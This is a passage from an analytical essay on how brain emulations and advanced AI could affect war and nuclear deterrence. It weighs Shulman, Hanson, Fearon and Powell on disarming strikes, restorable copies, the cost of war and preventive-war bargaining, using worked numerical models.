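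A defender can protect much of the system by disconnecting it from outside networks, and can check orders against random codes printed on paper. It can also arrange to retaliate without orders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

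### Whether several generations of weapons would be enough

Shulman and Armstrong don't say which weapons would let a leader many generations ahead disarm its rivals. They can't fairly be expected to, since the idea is that the leader would have weapons nobody has thought of yet.

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, is the most thorough reply. It is about advanced AI, including superintelligence, but most of it applies to emulations. He objects that if AI is assumed to be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is worth discussing, because a critic can always imagine a capability that defeats it. So he asks what even a very intelligent attacker would struggle to do.

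The leader could not be sure in advance that a disarming strike would work. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly at the same time, in an operation that nobody could test. If a thousand steps all had to succeed and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the plan would work only 37 per cent of the time. A planner could add backups, but would still have to estimate the odds from simulations, which include only the problems their makers thought of.

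The defender needs only a few bombs to get through and can keep changing how it hides and delivers them. Fearon points out that North Korea is very dangerous to invade, even though it has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

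History gives some support to both views. A submarine from 1926 had to surface regularly to charge its batteries, so a modern navy would find it easily. A century's lead could therefore defeat a particular way of hiding weapons. But other old methods remain useful to the defender. A bomb built to the designs of 1945 would fit in a shipping container, and a modern state would still have trouble finding it in a large port.

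Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Fearon dismisses superintelligence partly because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This worry is reasonable for superintelligence but weaker for emulations, because emulated engineers would be human engineers in large numbers with more time, and we have some idea of what such engineers can do.

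Speed is a bigger problem for Fearon's argument, because his countermeasures only work if the rival adopts them in time. Winter-Levy agrees that dangerous periods could arise if the leader's technology improved faster than its rivals adapted. Rivals would notice if the leader filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not know if it learned to get more out of the satellite images and recordings it already had. Ten thousand emulated analysts in a secret data centre would be well suited to this work.

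Writers on AI often discuss the question in terms of a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. The definition comes from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, who concludes that sole possession of powerful AI probably wouldn't provide such an advantage, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

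The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best-known writer who thinks the leader could disarm a nuclear rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claims that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. As Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe his method in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the leader would use better sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that this would work, partly because nuclear weapons are old, simple machines that nobody can hack directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that the leader would plausibly need to gain a very large lead quickly, and that theft and sabotage by rivals would make this harder.

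A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than a successful strike. The United States didn't use its four-year nuclear monopoly to rule the world, and it later lost to far weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. But a leader could gain from attacking one rival without controlling the world forever. Only the disarming strike matters to the question of war, so Coates's conclusion is less reassuring about war than it seems.

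Fearon's argument is stronger if the rival is alert and has years to prepare. Shulman and Armstrong could be right if the leader secretly gained a lead of many generations and the rival's trucks were in their garrisons. In most cases between these, the leader would be able to destroy far more of the rival's arsenal than before, but neither side would know how much more.

### What fear could do by itself

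The follower has to prepare for what the leader might be able to do. Fearon doubts that a government would launch a disarming strike in cold blood, and some history supports him. Pimpale reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, but no attack followed. Fearon is more worried about a severe crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

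A follower that doubted its weapons would survive an attack could decide to launch on warning, firing when its sensors report an attack and before anything lands. This keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos but makes false alarms much more dangerous. If there is one serious false alarm a year and leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on it, the risk of an accidental war over 30 years is 3 per cent. If having less time to think raises that chance to 1 in 100, the risk is 26 per cent.

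Emulations would leave the follower with much less time to think than the leader. In fifteen minutes, a leader's staff running at a hundred times human speed would have 25 hours to think. The follower's generals would have only the fifteen minutes, and would know that their opponents had longer.

The follower could also send its trucks out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea. This is a sensible precaution, but the leader might see it as preparation for an attack. It would also give the leader a reason to strike quickly, because a strike would be much less likely to work once the trucks had scattered. If the follower expected the leader to reason like this, it would want to disperse even earlier, on weaker evidence. War could then start even if neither side wanted it.

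A follower that feared losing its leaders or communications could let junior officers or a machine launch nuclear weapons without orders. Rendall and colleagues note that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to integrate AI in more dangerous ways when they are less confident that they could retaliate. Governments increasingly agree that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) points out that they haven't agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to this. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

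Goldstein and Salib describe a version of Dead Hand that would fire unless someone regularly sent it a coded message not to. It would be a very good defense against an attack on command links, because silencing the rival's leaders would launch the missiles, although a broken cable could also launch them.

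## What losses would mean to a state that can restore its people

If a disarming strike would probably miss something, the attacker has to decide how much it would mind the retaliation. The cost of war was

**C = F + (1 − p) × D + r × R**

where F is the cost of the fighting, D the further loss from defeat, r the chance of nuclear retaliation and R the damage it would do. For every government so far, dead citizens have made up a large part of F, D and R. Armies can already reduce F by sending machines instead of soldiers. Saved copies might reduce R, because a state could restart some of the people it lost.

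### When machines do the fighting

Most disputes between states end in a deal because a war would hurt both sides. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects governments to fight more often once one side or both can do so without risking people. A leader who risks only machines needs less public support and can fight over matters that are not worth a soldier's life.

Gartzke also expects wars between robots to be less likely to settle disputes. Ordinary fighting reveals how strong each side is and how much it is willing to suffer to get its way. When robots fight, both sides learn whose robots are better, but the loser can build more and still refuse to give in. Gartzke compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when Saddam Hussein held on to Kuwait as long as the coalition attacked only from the air.

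A side that wants a decisive result will therefore look for something its enemy can't easily replace. That may be factories at first, but Gartzke thinks it will often be civilians, since few soldiers would be within reach. In Somalia, a warlord's forces killed 18 Americans and President Clinton withdrew US troops. Wrecking 18 robots would hardly have had the same effect. Gartzke also points to the Second World War, which Britain and the United States entered hoping that precise bombing would spare them another trench war. Their bomber crews could rarely hit a factory, and the two governments ended up bombing whole cities.

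Some machines might be too valuable to risk at all. Britain and Germany spent fortunes on battleships before 1914, then kept them mostly in port during the war because each feared losing its fleet. A data centre full of emulations would be closer in value to a battleship than to an expendable drone.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry more about domestic politics. When a strong country invades a weak one with autonomous weapons, few of its own soldiers die, so fewer voters object. A clash of unmanned forces between equals seems low-risk to start, but it might then escalate. They argue that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve, even if the weapons also kill fewer civilians, because the fear of losing its own soldiers had restrained the attacker. Partly for this reason, they want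 armies to keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield.

*Ghost in the Machine*, a historical essay from 2025, reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that machine wars will be easier to start and harder to finish, and that killing people will remain the aim because human suffering has the most effect on political will. But this is another argument from history, and there has been little direct testing of whether drones make wars more frequent. The war in Ukraine supports the claim that such wars are harder to finish, but not the claim that they are easier to start. By one estimate Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and neither those losses nor hundreds of thousands of human casualties ended the war. But Russia began it by sending in some 150,000 soldiers, so cheap machines can't explain why it started.

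The ability to restore dead soldiers as emulations would make little difference to a state with AI-controlled drones, because it can already fight without risking soldiers. Restoring people could matter more when the enemy strikes back at the state's own cities.

### Shulman's two powers

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other by striking first, but retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, attacking would be disastrous because each faces a 90 per cent chance of death. But if they belong to superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the good of the group, the state can replace them "as new hardware is constructed using the spoils of war". Shulman thinks the loss would be no worse for them than the deletions that happen on an ordinary working day.

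Some people already hold beliefs that would let them regard being restored from a backup as survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is not identity but psychological continuity, the chain of overlapping mental connections between a person today and a person next year. On this view, losing the original is like waking up with no memory of a night's drinking, because a copy restored from last night's save has nearly all of that continuity. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies.

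The survey only weakly supports the 90 per cent case. The traveller steps out of the machine with every memory intact, while a citizen restored after a war might have lost months. As Shulman notes, the survey asked only about a person's successors. It didn't ask whether somebody should be content to die because a copy made years ago is still running and has lived a separate life since.

A person could also reject Parfit's view and still accept deletion. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her life's projects. A state could pick such people to scan and then strengthen their loyalty through training.

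He expects competition to spread these attitudes. If wages barely cover the rent of a computer, copies that accept deletion only have to be slightly more productive to outbid everyone else for hardware. A government could forbid the practice, but its economy would grow more slowly than those of countries that allowed it, and it might lift the ban out of fear.

### Rebuilding from a tenth

An economy cut to a tenth of its size has to double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to recover. That takes a little over three months if it doubles every month, and more than three years if it doubles every year. Saved copies of people don't shorten the wait for hardware. *If Uploads Come First* points out that the number of uploads can grow only as fast as factories can build brains and bodies for them.

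In Shulman's example, the victor rebuilds with the spoils, but its first strike has completely destroyed the other power. Such a strike would leave land, ore and sunlight, but no working computers. The table shows how much the spoils could help if the two economies were the same size before the war.

| Part of the rival's economy the attacker can use | Attacker's size afterwards, compared with before | Doublings needed to recover |
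|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 35% | 1.5 |
| Half | 60% | 0.7 |
| All | 110% | None |

The attacker would have to capture more than 90 per cent of its rival in working order to end up larger than it started. A superorganism might tolerate such a war, but it would almost never become richer through one, so it would need another motive, such as getting rid of an enemy.

The thought experiment also leaves out the rest of the world. Suppose a third state was as large as the attacker before the war and was untouched by it. If the attacker captures nothing useful, the third state is now ten times its size. The attacker regains its old size after 3.3 doublings, but if the third state grows at the same rate, it is still ten times larger. The war would then have made the third state dominant, even if the attacker started it to become dominant itself.

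Even the figure of 3.3 doublings assumes that the surviving economy works as a smaller version of the original. An enemy could prevent this by targeting power stations, transformers and chip factories. If repairing the grid takes a year, and the damaged economy then doubles every two years instead of every year, recovery takes 7.6 years instead of 3.3.

The saved copies would be easier to protect than the machines. A state running 10,000 copies of a hundred people could store just the hundred originals, which would fit on fewer than 30,000 large hard drives, and keep several sets in different mines. But the originals would lack whatever their copies had learned since. Hanson thinks emulations could save themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, though a save kept in the same building would be lost if the building were destroyed. Sending a full copy to a distant bunker could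 take weeks. Sending only the changes would be quicker, but engineers restored after a war might still have forgotten their latest work.

Saved copies protect only people who have been scanned. Suppose a country has 300 million human citizens and 10,000 emulations, and retaliation destroys 90 per cent of each. The 270 million humans would be permanently dead, but the state could eventually restart the 9,000 emulations. If the number of emulations doubled every year, they would take about 15 years to outnumber the humans. Shulman's case therefore describes a country where emulation is long established, not the first country to develop it.

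The country's rulers might not be restorable either. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so a president couldn't store a copy and keep governing as a biological human. To become restorable, the president would have to die and let an emulation take over, and might well be reluctant to do so if unsure of Parfit's view that such a copy preserves what matters in survival.

Gartzke's argument about robots also applies to emulations. If destroying them no longer hurts a state, its rival will look for targets whose loss does. It could attack human towns, the power grid and any archive it found. Saved copies would therefore reduce R by less than the value of the people they could bring back.

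### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson grants that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are an easy way to get it. The parts of a single brain share aims more than the members of a family do, and a team or firm shares them more than a nation. Hanson takes this as a sign that keeping everyone's values the same gets harder as a group grows. Copies doing different jobs would adapt to them and start to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources.

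Shulman's remedy is to keep restarting copies from the same saved version, but each restart would erase what the copies had learned. Hanson doubts that merging copies could solve this. If one copy spends a year on submarine reactors and another spends it on radar, there may be no easy way to combine them into a mind that knows both. The group can keep the two specialists and let them drift apart, or it can go back to an original who is worse at each job. Hanson also suspects that extreme loyalty would involve some loss, perhaps of mental agility, because evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams.

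Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would achieve most of what Shulman wants. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with a certain amount of money and to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Hanson compares this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them. He thinks people would need much less than devotion to a superorganism to accept such terms.

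The objection about learning is strong for weapons designers, whom a state could hardly reset every evening. It is weaker for guards and drone operators, who mostly need to repeat the same tasks reliably. Hanson accepts that shared values work better in smaller groups, and an army is much smaller than a nation. A government might therefore get an army of superorganisms without a nation of them. Its soldiers would then be very brave, but in the 90 per cent case the civilians would have to accept their losses too.

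Contracts could replace some of the loyalty. A self-interested emulation might take a dangerous post if the state promised to restart it from a recent save. But after the exchange Shulman describes, the state would have computers for only one emulation in ten. If the economy doubled every year, the rest would wait a little over two years on average. They might not mind the delay. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes emulations that archive themselves and wake now and then to see what has changed. They would have more reason to worry that the promise would be broken, because whoever was in charge after the war might prefer to use scarce chips for more copies of the best engineer.

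### War among emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that poverty could make war more likely among emulations, whose wages would barely cover the cost of their hardware. But he also expects most emulations to have many years of experience, and older ones to prefer peace to excitement, which suggests less war.

Hanson had made a similar argument about humans in *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?* (2001), which forecast that war casualties might fall by 30 to 50 per cent or more per decade for the next few decades because there would be fewer young men relative to old ones. Russia and Ukraine, where the median age is around 40, have since fought one of the deadliest wars of the century. The argument may be even weaker for emulations, because a brain scanned at 30 and run for a century would have an old person's memories but perhaps still a young person's hormones.

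Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few big cities, which he thinks would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. These cities would also make good targets. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to hold a normal conversation, because signals would take too long to travel further. If a state spread its fast minds across the country to protect them from nuclear attack, they could no longer work closely together.

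Hanson also writes that emulations would fear war's destruction even though they need not fear death. When a copy made for an afternoon's task ends, its longer-lived original carries on, and he thinks emulations would regard the afternoon as something they had chosen not to remember. But a war that destroyed the computers, the archives and the economy that maintains them would end every copy. Each emulation would also lose more than a human would, since minds that don't age could otherwise have lived as long as their civilisation. An emulation might therefore be very brave in a small war and very cautious about a nuclear one, which is the reverse of what Shulman expects of superorganisms.

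Hanson's chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) describes emulations that identify less with their own personalities and more with their teams. This resembles soldiers' loyalty to their unit and is much narrower than loyalty to everyone copied from the same person. He also expects the emulations' cities to be toxic to humans, who would live elsewhere on income from their investments in the emulations' economy. An enemy could bomb the cities, which would ruin the humans without killing them, or bomb the places where the humans lived, killing people who could not be restored.

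### Whether the war pays

All the numbers in this calculation are assumptions. Let the attacker's whole economy be worth 100. It has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and victory is worth 50, or half of a rival of the same size. The fighting and the risk of defeat together cost 20. If the rival can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, war pays:

**0.9 × 50 − 20 = +25**

Now give the rival the 200 warheads of the earlier example, with an 87 per cent chance that at least one survives. If the survivors would do damage worth 30, the war just fails to pay:

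**25 − 0.87 × 30 = about −1**

Finally, suppose the attacker can restore much of what it loses, and so counts the damage at a third of its full value:

**25 − 0.87 × 30 × ⅓ = about +16**

Saved copies have made the war profitable, but it was so close to breaking even that a 5 per cent discount would have been enough. A slightly better chance of winning would have done it too. Heavier retaliation is a harder test:

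| Retaliation | Chance | Damage | Result, losses counted in full | Result, losses counted at a third | War pays if the attacker counts losses at less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few warheads | 87% | 30 | −1 | +16 | 96% |
| Shulman's 90 per cent | 100% | 90 | −65 | −5 | 28% |
| Ten times the value of victory | 87% | 500 | −410 | −120 | 6% |

Whether the expected gain from war is positive depends mainly on r × R, the expected damage from retaliation, which must be below 25. Raising the chance of victory to 100 per cent would increase the expected gain by only 5. Capturing the whole rival instead of half would add 45, which still wouldn't offset Shulman's 90 per cent loss if the attacker counted its losses in full. Unless the attacker can lower r by disarming its rival, the result depends on R and how heavily the attacker weighs it.

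That weight can be written as

**w = u + (1 − u) × d**

where u is the share of the damage that nobody can restore, and d is how much a restorable loss still hurts, because of the delay, the missing memories and the chance that the restart never happens. A weight of one third would fit a state that could restore four fifths of what it lost and minded those losses a sixth as much as permanent ones. In the country with 300 million humans and 10,000 emulations, u is close to 1, so w is too, and saved copies hardly change the result.

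This assumes that the government counts its citizens' losses as its own. An emulated dictator with copies in several bunkers might care little about the deaths of millions of humans. Gartzke warns that a government with robots to fight its wars and control its streets needs its people's loyalty less. Under such a ruler, w could be low long before most of the population could be restored.

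## Why states might fight instead of making a deal

Even when this calculation favors war, attacking can be a mistake, because the attacker might have gained more by demanding concessions in exchange for peace. Fighting is destructive, so whatever division two governments expect after a war, both would have more if they agreed to the same division beforehand. The central puzzle about war, according to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), is why governments that understand this ever fight.

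### The deals that beat a war

Fearon's example has two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. These splits are the bargaining range. In general, both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives the leader a share between

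**p − a and p + b**

where p is the leader's chance of winning, and a and b are what the war would cost the leader and the follower, as fractions of the stake. The range is a + b wide, so it stays open as long as war costs anything.

Even when the balance of power is lopsided, there are still deals that both sides should prefer to war. Suppose emulations raise the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. The leader now expects to gain $70 from a war and the follower expects to lose $10, so the follower should accept almost any terms. If both sides recognise that the leader has an overwhelming advantage, the follower should surrender rather than fight.

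Cheap war is more worrying. If robots and saved copies cut the cost from $20 to $5 a side, the range shrinks to between $45 and $55. A bigger prize has the same effect, because the cost matters relative to the prize. A deal still exists, but a much smaller mistake can make negotiators miss it.

Fearon finds three reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal. They may hide what they know, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, or they may both want something they can't divide. He sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while their citizens suffer the harm, though he thinks the second kind matters a great deal in practice.

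### Prizes that seem impossible to share

Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because rivals can take turns, draw lots or pay each other instead of dividing the prize. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, but that would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody suggested it. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

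Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 56 per cent of the prize to the leader and 24 per cent to the follower. Drawing lots at the same odds would destroy none of the prize, so it would be worth 70 per cent to the leader and 30 per cent to the follower. Both would prefer the lottery, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

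Most of what makes emulation valuable is easy to share, although a monopoly on it is indivisible. The leader could sell the follower a tenth of its machine time, or run the follower's own scanned engineers for a fee. The two could also draw lots for a monopoly, but the loser would have to shut down its programme and keep it shut. No court could enforce that, so the deal would again depend on trust.

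### Strength that nobody can count

Suppose each side in the $100 example is certain that it would win. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Less confidence can also rule out a deal. If war costs each side $20, no split will satisfy both once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent. If it costs each side $5, the threshold falls to 110 per cent, which two governments would exceed if each put its chances at 56 per cent.

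Rational governments with the same information should agree about the odds of winning a war, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to information that one side keeps secret. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but Russia saw no need to make real concessions to a country it considered weaker. Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have helped Russia to stop the plan.

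Emulations would be even harder to assess than the Japanese army. A foreign intelligence service could estimate the leader's computing power from buildings, chip purchases and electricity use, but not how much of it each mind needs or how fast the minds run, because these depend on software. On the earlier figures, seven gigawatts would run ten thousand minds. If the leader's engineers had secretly made the software a thousand times more efficient, the same buildings with enough memory might run ten million minds on the same power.

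The emulations' skill would be just as hard for a rival to observe. From a satellite, a data centre running new recruits looks the same as one running copies of the best submarine hunter. The leading state could also switch from one to the other by loading different files, much faster than a navy could replace cargo ships with submarines, so an accurate count in June might be out of date by July.

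Rendall and colleagues find the same problem in AI, which they say "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then expect to win. The same applies to emulations, which would be good at breaking into networks and would leave few signs of it.

A leader might be unable to convince its rival of its strength, or might prefer to hide it. A leader with few emulations would claim to have many, so the follower would have no reason to believe a leader that really did have many. A leader that had learned to find submarines would keep quiet, as Japan did, because the follower would respond by hiding its submarines better. The leader could prove that it had good minds by publishing a stream of inventions, but proving that those minds could win a war would be much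 harder unless it revealed how.

Fearon's evidence from July 1914 shows how little weight a government's warnings carry when it might be bluffing. Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army, but such actions can themselves cause the war.

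The follower also has private information about how much it would mind the losses. Suppose the odds are even and war is worth $30 to the leader. A follower that expects war to cost it $10 will give up at most $60 of the $100 to avoid one, while a follower that expects it to cost $30 will give up as much as $80. The leader thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it faces the second kind. If it demands $60, either kind of follower will agree and it gets $60. If it demands $80, it gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = $65 on average. The leader therefore does better on average by demanding $80, despite a 30 per cent chance of causing a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

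Saved copies would make this guess harder. A government could announce that its leaders and best scientists were stored in several mines and that it no longer feared bombing much. It could say this even if it were false, and the leading state couldn't check without finding the mines. If the leading state treated a true claim as a bluff, it would demand more than the other government would accept.

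Some secrets would get out. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American work on artificial superintelligence (ASI) closely and doubts that American projects are secure enough to stop it. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so a government with good spies could still misjudge what they find. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. This uncertainty should discourage a deliberate attack on a rival's programme, but it does less to prevent two governments from stumbling into war over something else while each overrates its own strength.

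### When both sides know the truth

Better information doesn't always help states reach a deal. Powell points out that Britain was very uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and kept making concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. As it learned more, it became more willing to fight, because it found that it would rather fight his government than satisfy it. If ignorance had been the only problem, Britain would have made a larger offer once it knew what Hitler wanted.

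States can end up fighting instead of making a deal when one side is about to become much stronger. Powell analyses this in a contest with no fixed end, but two periods are enough to show the idea. Each period has a stake worth 1. The follower would win a war in the first period with probability d₁ and a war in the second with a lower probability, d₂, because the leader will have grown stronger by then. Whoever wins a war in the first period gets both stakes. Suppose for the moment that war costs nothing and that the follower values both periods equally.

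A war now is worth 2 × d₁ to the follower. To keep the peace, the leader can hand over everything today, which is worth 1. But tomorrow the leader has no reason to offer more than d₂, since that is all the follower could then expect from fighting. The follower attacks if 2 × d₁ is greater than 1 + d₂, which is the same as

**d₁ − d₂ > 1 − d₁**

The left side is the strength the follower loses by waiting. The right side is the most the leader can offer the follower today beyond what it could expect from fighting.

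Suppose d₁ is 0.6. If d₂ is 0.3, war is worth 1.2 to the follower and waiting is worth 1.3, so it accepts the deal. If d₂ is 0.1, waiting is worth only 1.1, and the follower attacks even though the leader has offered it everything today. A promise of a fifth of tomorrow's stake would make waiting worth as much as war, and since real wars are destructive, both sides would then be better off at peace. But tomorrow the follower will be able to extract only a tenth. It knows the leader will be tempted to break the promise, and it has no way to punish the leader for doing so.

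Both sides correctly judge the balance of power, now and later, and their agreement about it helps to cause the war. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The follower might therefore attack even if it expects the leader never to use force, because it could still expect to lose its markets, its allies and eventually its say over its own laws.

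Such motives are common in history. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

### How fast the follower falls behind

The speed of the leader's growth decides how far d₂ falls. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that the follower starts out one and a half times as strong as the leader, which gives it the 60 per cent chance in the example. The leader then starts to grow and the follower doesn't. If each period lasts a year, war now is worth 1.2 to the follower, and waiting is worth the following:

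| Leader's doubling time | Follower's chance after a year | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | under 0.1% | 1.00 | War |
| 3 months | 9% | 1.09 | War |
| 6 months | 27% | 1.27 | Peace |
| 1 year | 43% | 1.43 | Peace |
| 2 years | 51% | 1.51 | Peace |

The threshold between war and peace is a doubling time of between four and five months, with shorter doubling times leading to war. Hanson's forecast of a month is well below that threshold, and Forethought's starting estimate of a year is well above it.

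But the table counts the second year as no more valuable than the first. In a growing economy, more of what the two states are arguing about lies in the future, where the leader's promises are weakest. If the later stake is worth g times today's, the condition becomes

**(d₁ − d₂) × g > 1 − d₁**

If d₁ is 0.6, d₂ is 0.3 and g is 1, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.4, so there is peace. If the stake doubles, the left side rises to 0.6 and the follower attacks. A longer future also raises g. If the second period is followed by eight more like it, g is 9, and a fall of five percentage points in the follower's chances is enough to cause war.

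If the follower declines slowly, the leader has time to make concessions in stages. Suppose the stakes are spread equally over ten years and the follower has a 60 per cent chance of winning them all by attacking now. Attacking is then worth six years' stakes, so the leader could keep the peace by handing over everything for six years. This works only if the follower weakens gradually as it receives the concessions. If its strength stayed the same and then suddenly collapsed, it could accept concessions for several years and attack just before the collapse. A late, abrupt breakthrough in emulation is therefore more dangerous than steady progress, even if both leave the states in the same final position.

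The destruction caused by war makes peace easier. Powell finds that when states are patient and the contest is long, preventive war requires

**(d₁ − d₂) × (1 − c) > c**

where c is the fraction of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 10 per cent, the follower's chance must fall by more than 11 points. If war destroys a third, it must fall by more than 50 points. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough. These figures assume that the leader will later concede everything it couldn't have won by fighting. A leader that drove a harder bargain would make war more likely.

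A follower that attacked a nuclear-armed leader would risk far more than half of what it has. The model therefore suggests that a nuclear-armed follower would start a preventive war against such a leader only if it expected its attack to stay small.

Growth can also make peace easier to reach. If the leader and follower start with economies of the same size and the leader's doubles every month, after a year the leader could pay the follower's entire original income with less than a four-thousandth of its own. The model assumes that a government values twice the wealth twice as highly, but a government that could count on keeping its present wealth might refuse to gamble for more. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect that rapid growth could ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. The follower would still depend on the leader's goodwill, but the leader would need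 to be only very slightly generous.

### Deals that change who is stronger

Some concessions themselves alter the balance of power. Powell cites Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. A state that gives up territory of this kind is weaker in the next negotiation, so the other side can ask for more.

Fearon showed in later work that a government facing this problem may still be able to keep making small concessions without a war, as long as each one shifts the balance only slightly. Powell then showed that bargaining can break down if a concession shifts power sharply, as when a state gives up the one mountain pass that protects it. If war destroys a fraction c of the stake, the shift must be at least c / (1 − c) to make war certain. For a war that destroys a fifth of the stake, that is 25 percentage points.

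A leader could keep the peace by sending the follower chips, ten thousand at a time, and stop if relations got worse. Sharing the missing rule for how neurons work would be more like giving up the mountain pass, because it could make a follower with enough chips much stronger at once, and the leader could never take the rule back. If neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation, the follower will want that rule, which the leader can't safely hand over in parts. The leader might offer the labour of its emulations instead, but the follower couldn't rely on it because the leader could cut it off at any time.

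First-strike advantages cause trouble in a related way, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first.

Powell also considers a state that could deter its rival forever but finds the cost unbearable. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether the United States had a duty to start the war at the best moment. The two countries nevertheless stayed at peace for the rest of the Cold War. A follower that had to replace its submarines, decoys and command links every time the leader's emulated engineers caught up might also be tempted to start a war, and it would have less money to spend on deterrence.

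Rulers may have their own reasons to fight. Suppose a president has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power after a compromise and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, and that the ruling faction controls nine tenths of the country's wealth while its rival controls the rest. A dollar gained by compromise is then worth 50 cents to the president's faction, while a dollar gained by victory is worth 82. Powell shows that this difference can eliminate the bargaining range even if the country as a whole would prefer a settlement. The motive might be strong in a follower whose citizens blamed the government for falling behind. It would be weaker in a state whose ruler could already rely on a loyal emulated police force to stay in office.

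### What studies of the AI race expect

The nearest thing to evidence about emulations is research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three ways in which a race for AGI might lead to preventive war. It concluded that war was unlikely, but a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

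The framework has four variables, quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well the available forms of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. To choose war, a government has to expect a large shift that leaves it exposed to a hostile rival and believe that force is a cost-effective way to prevent it. The second condition is very hard to meet against a nuclear power.

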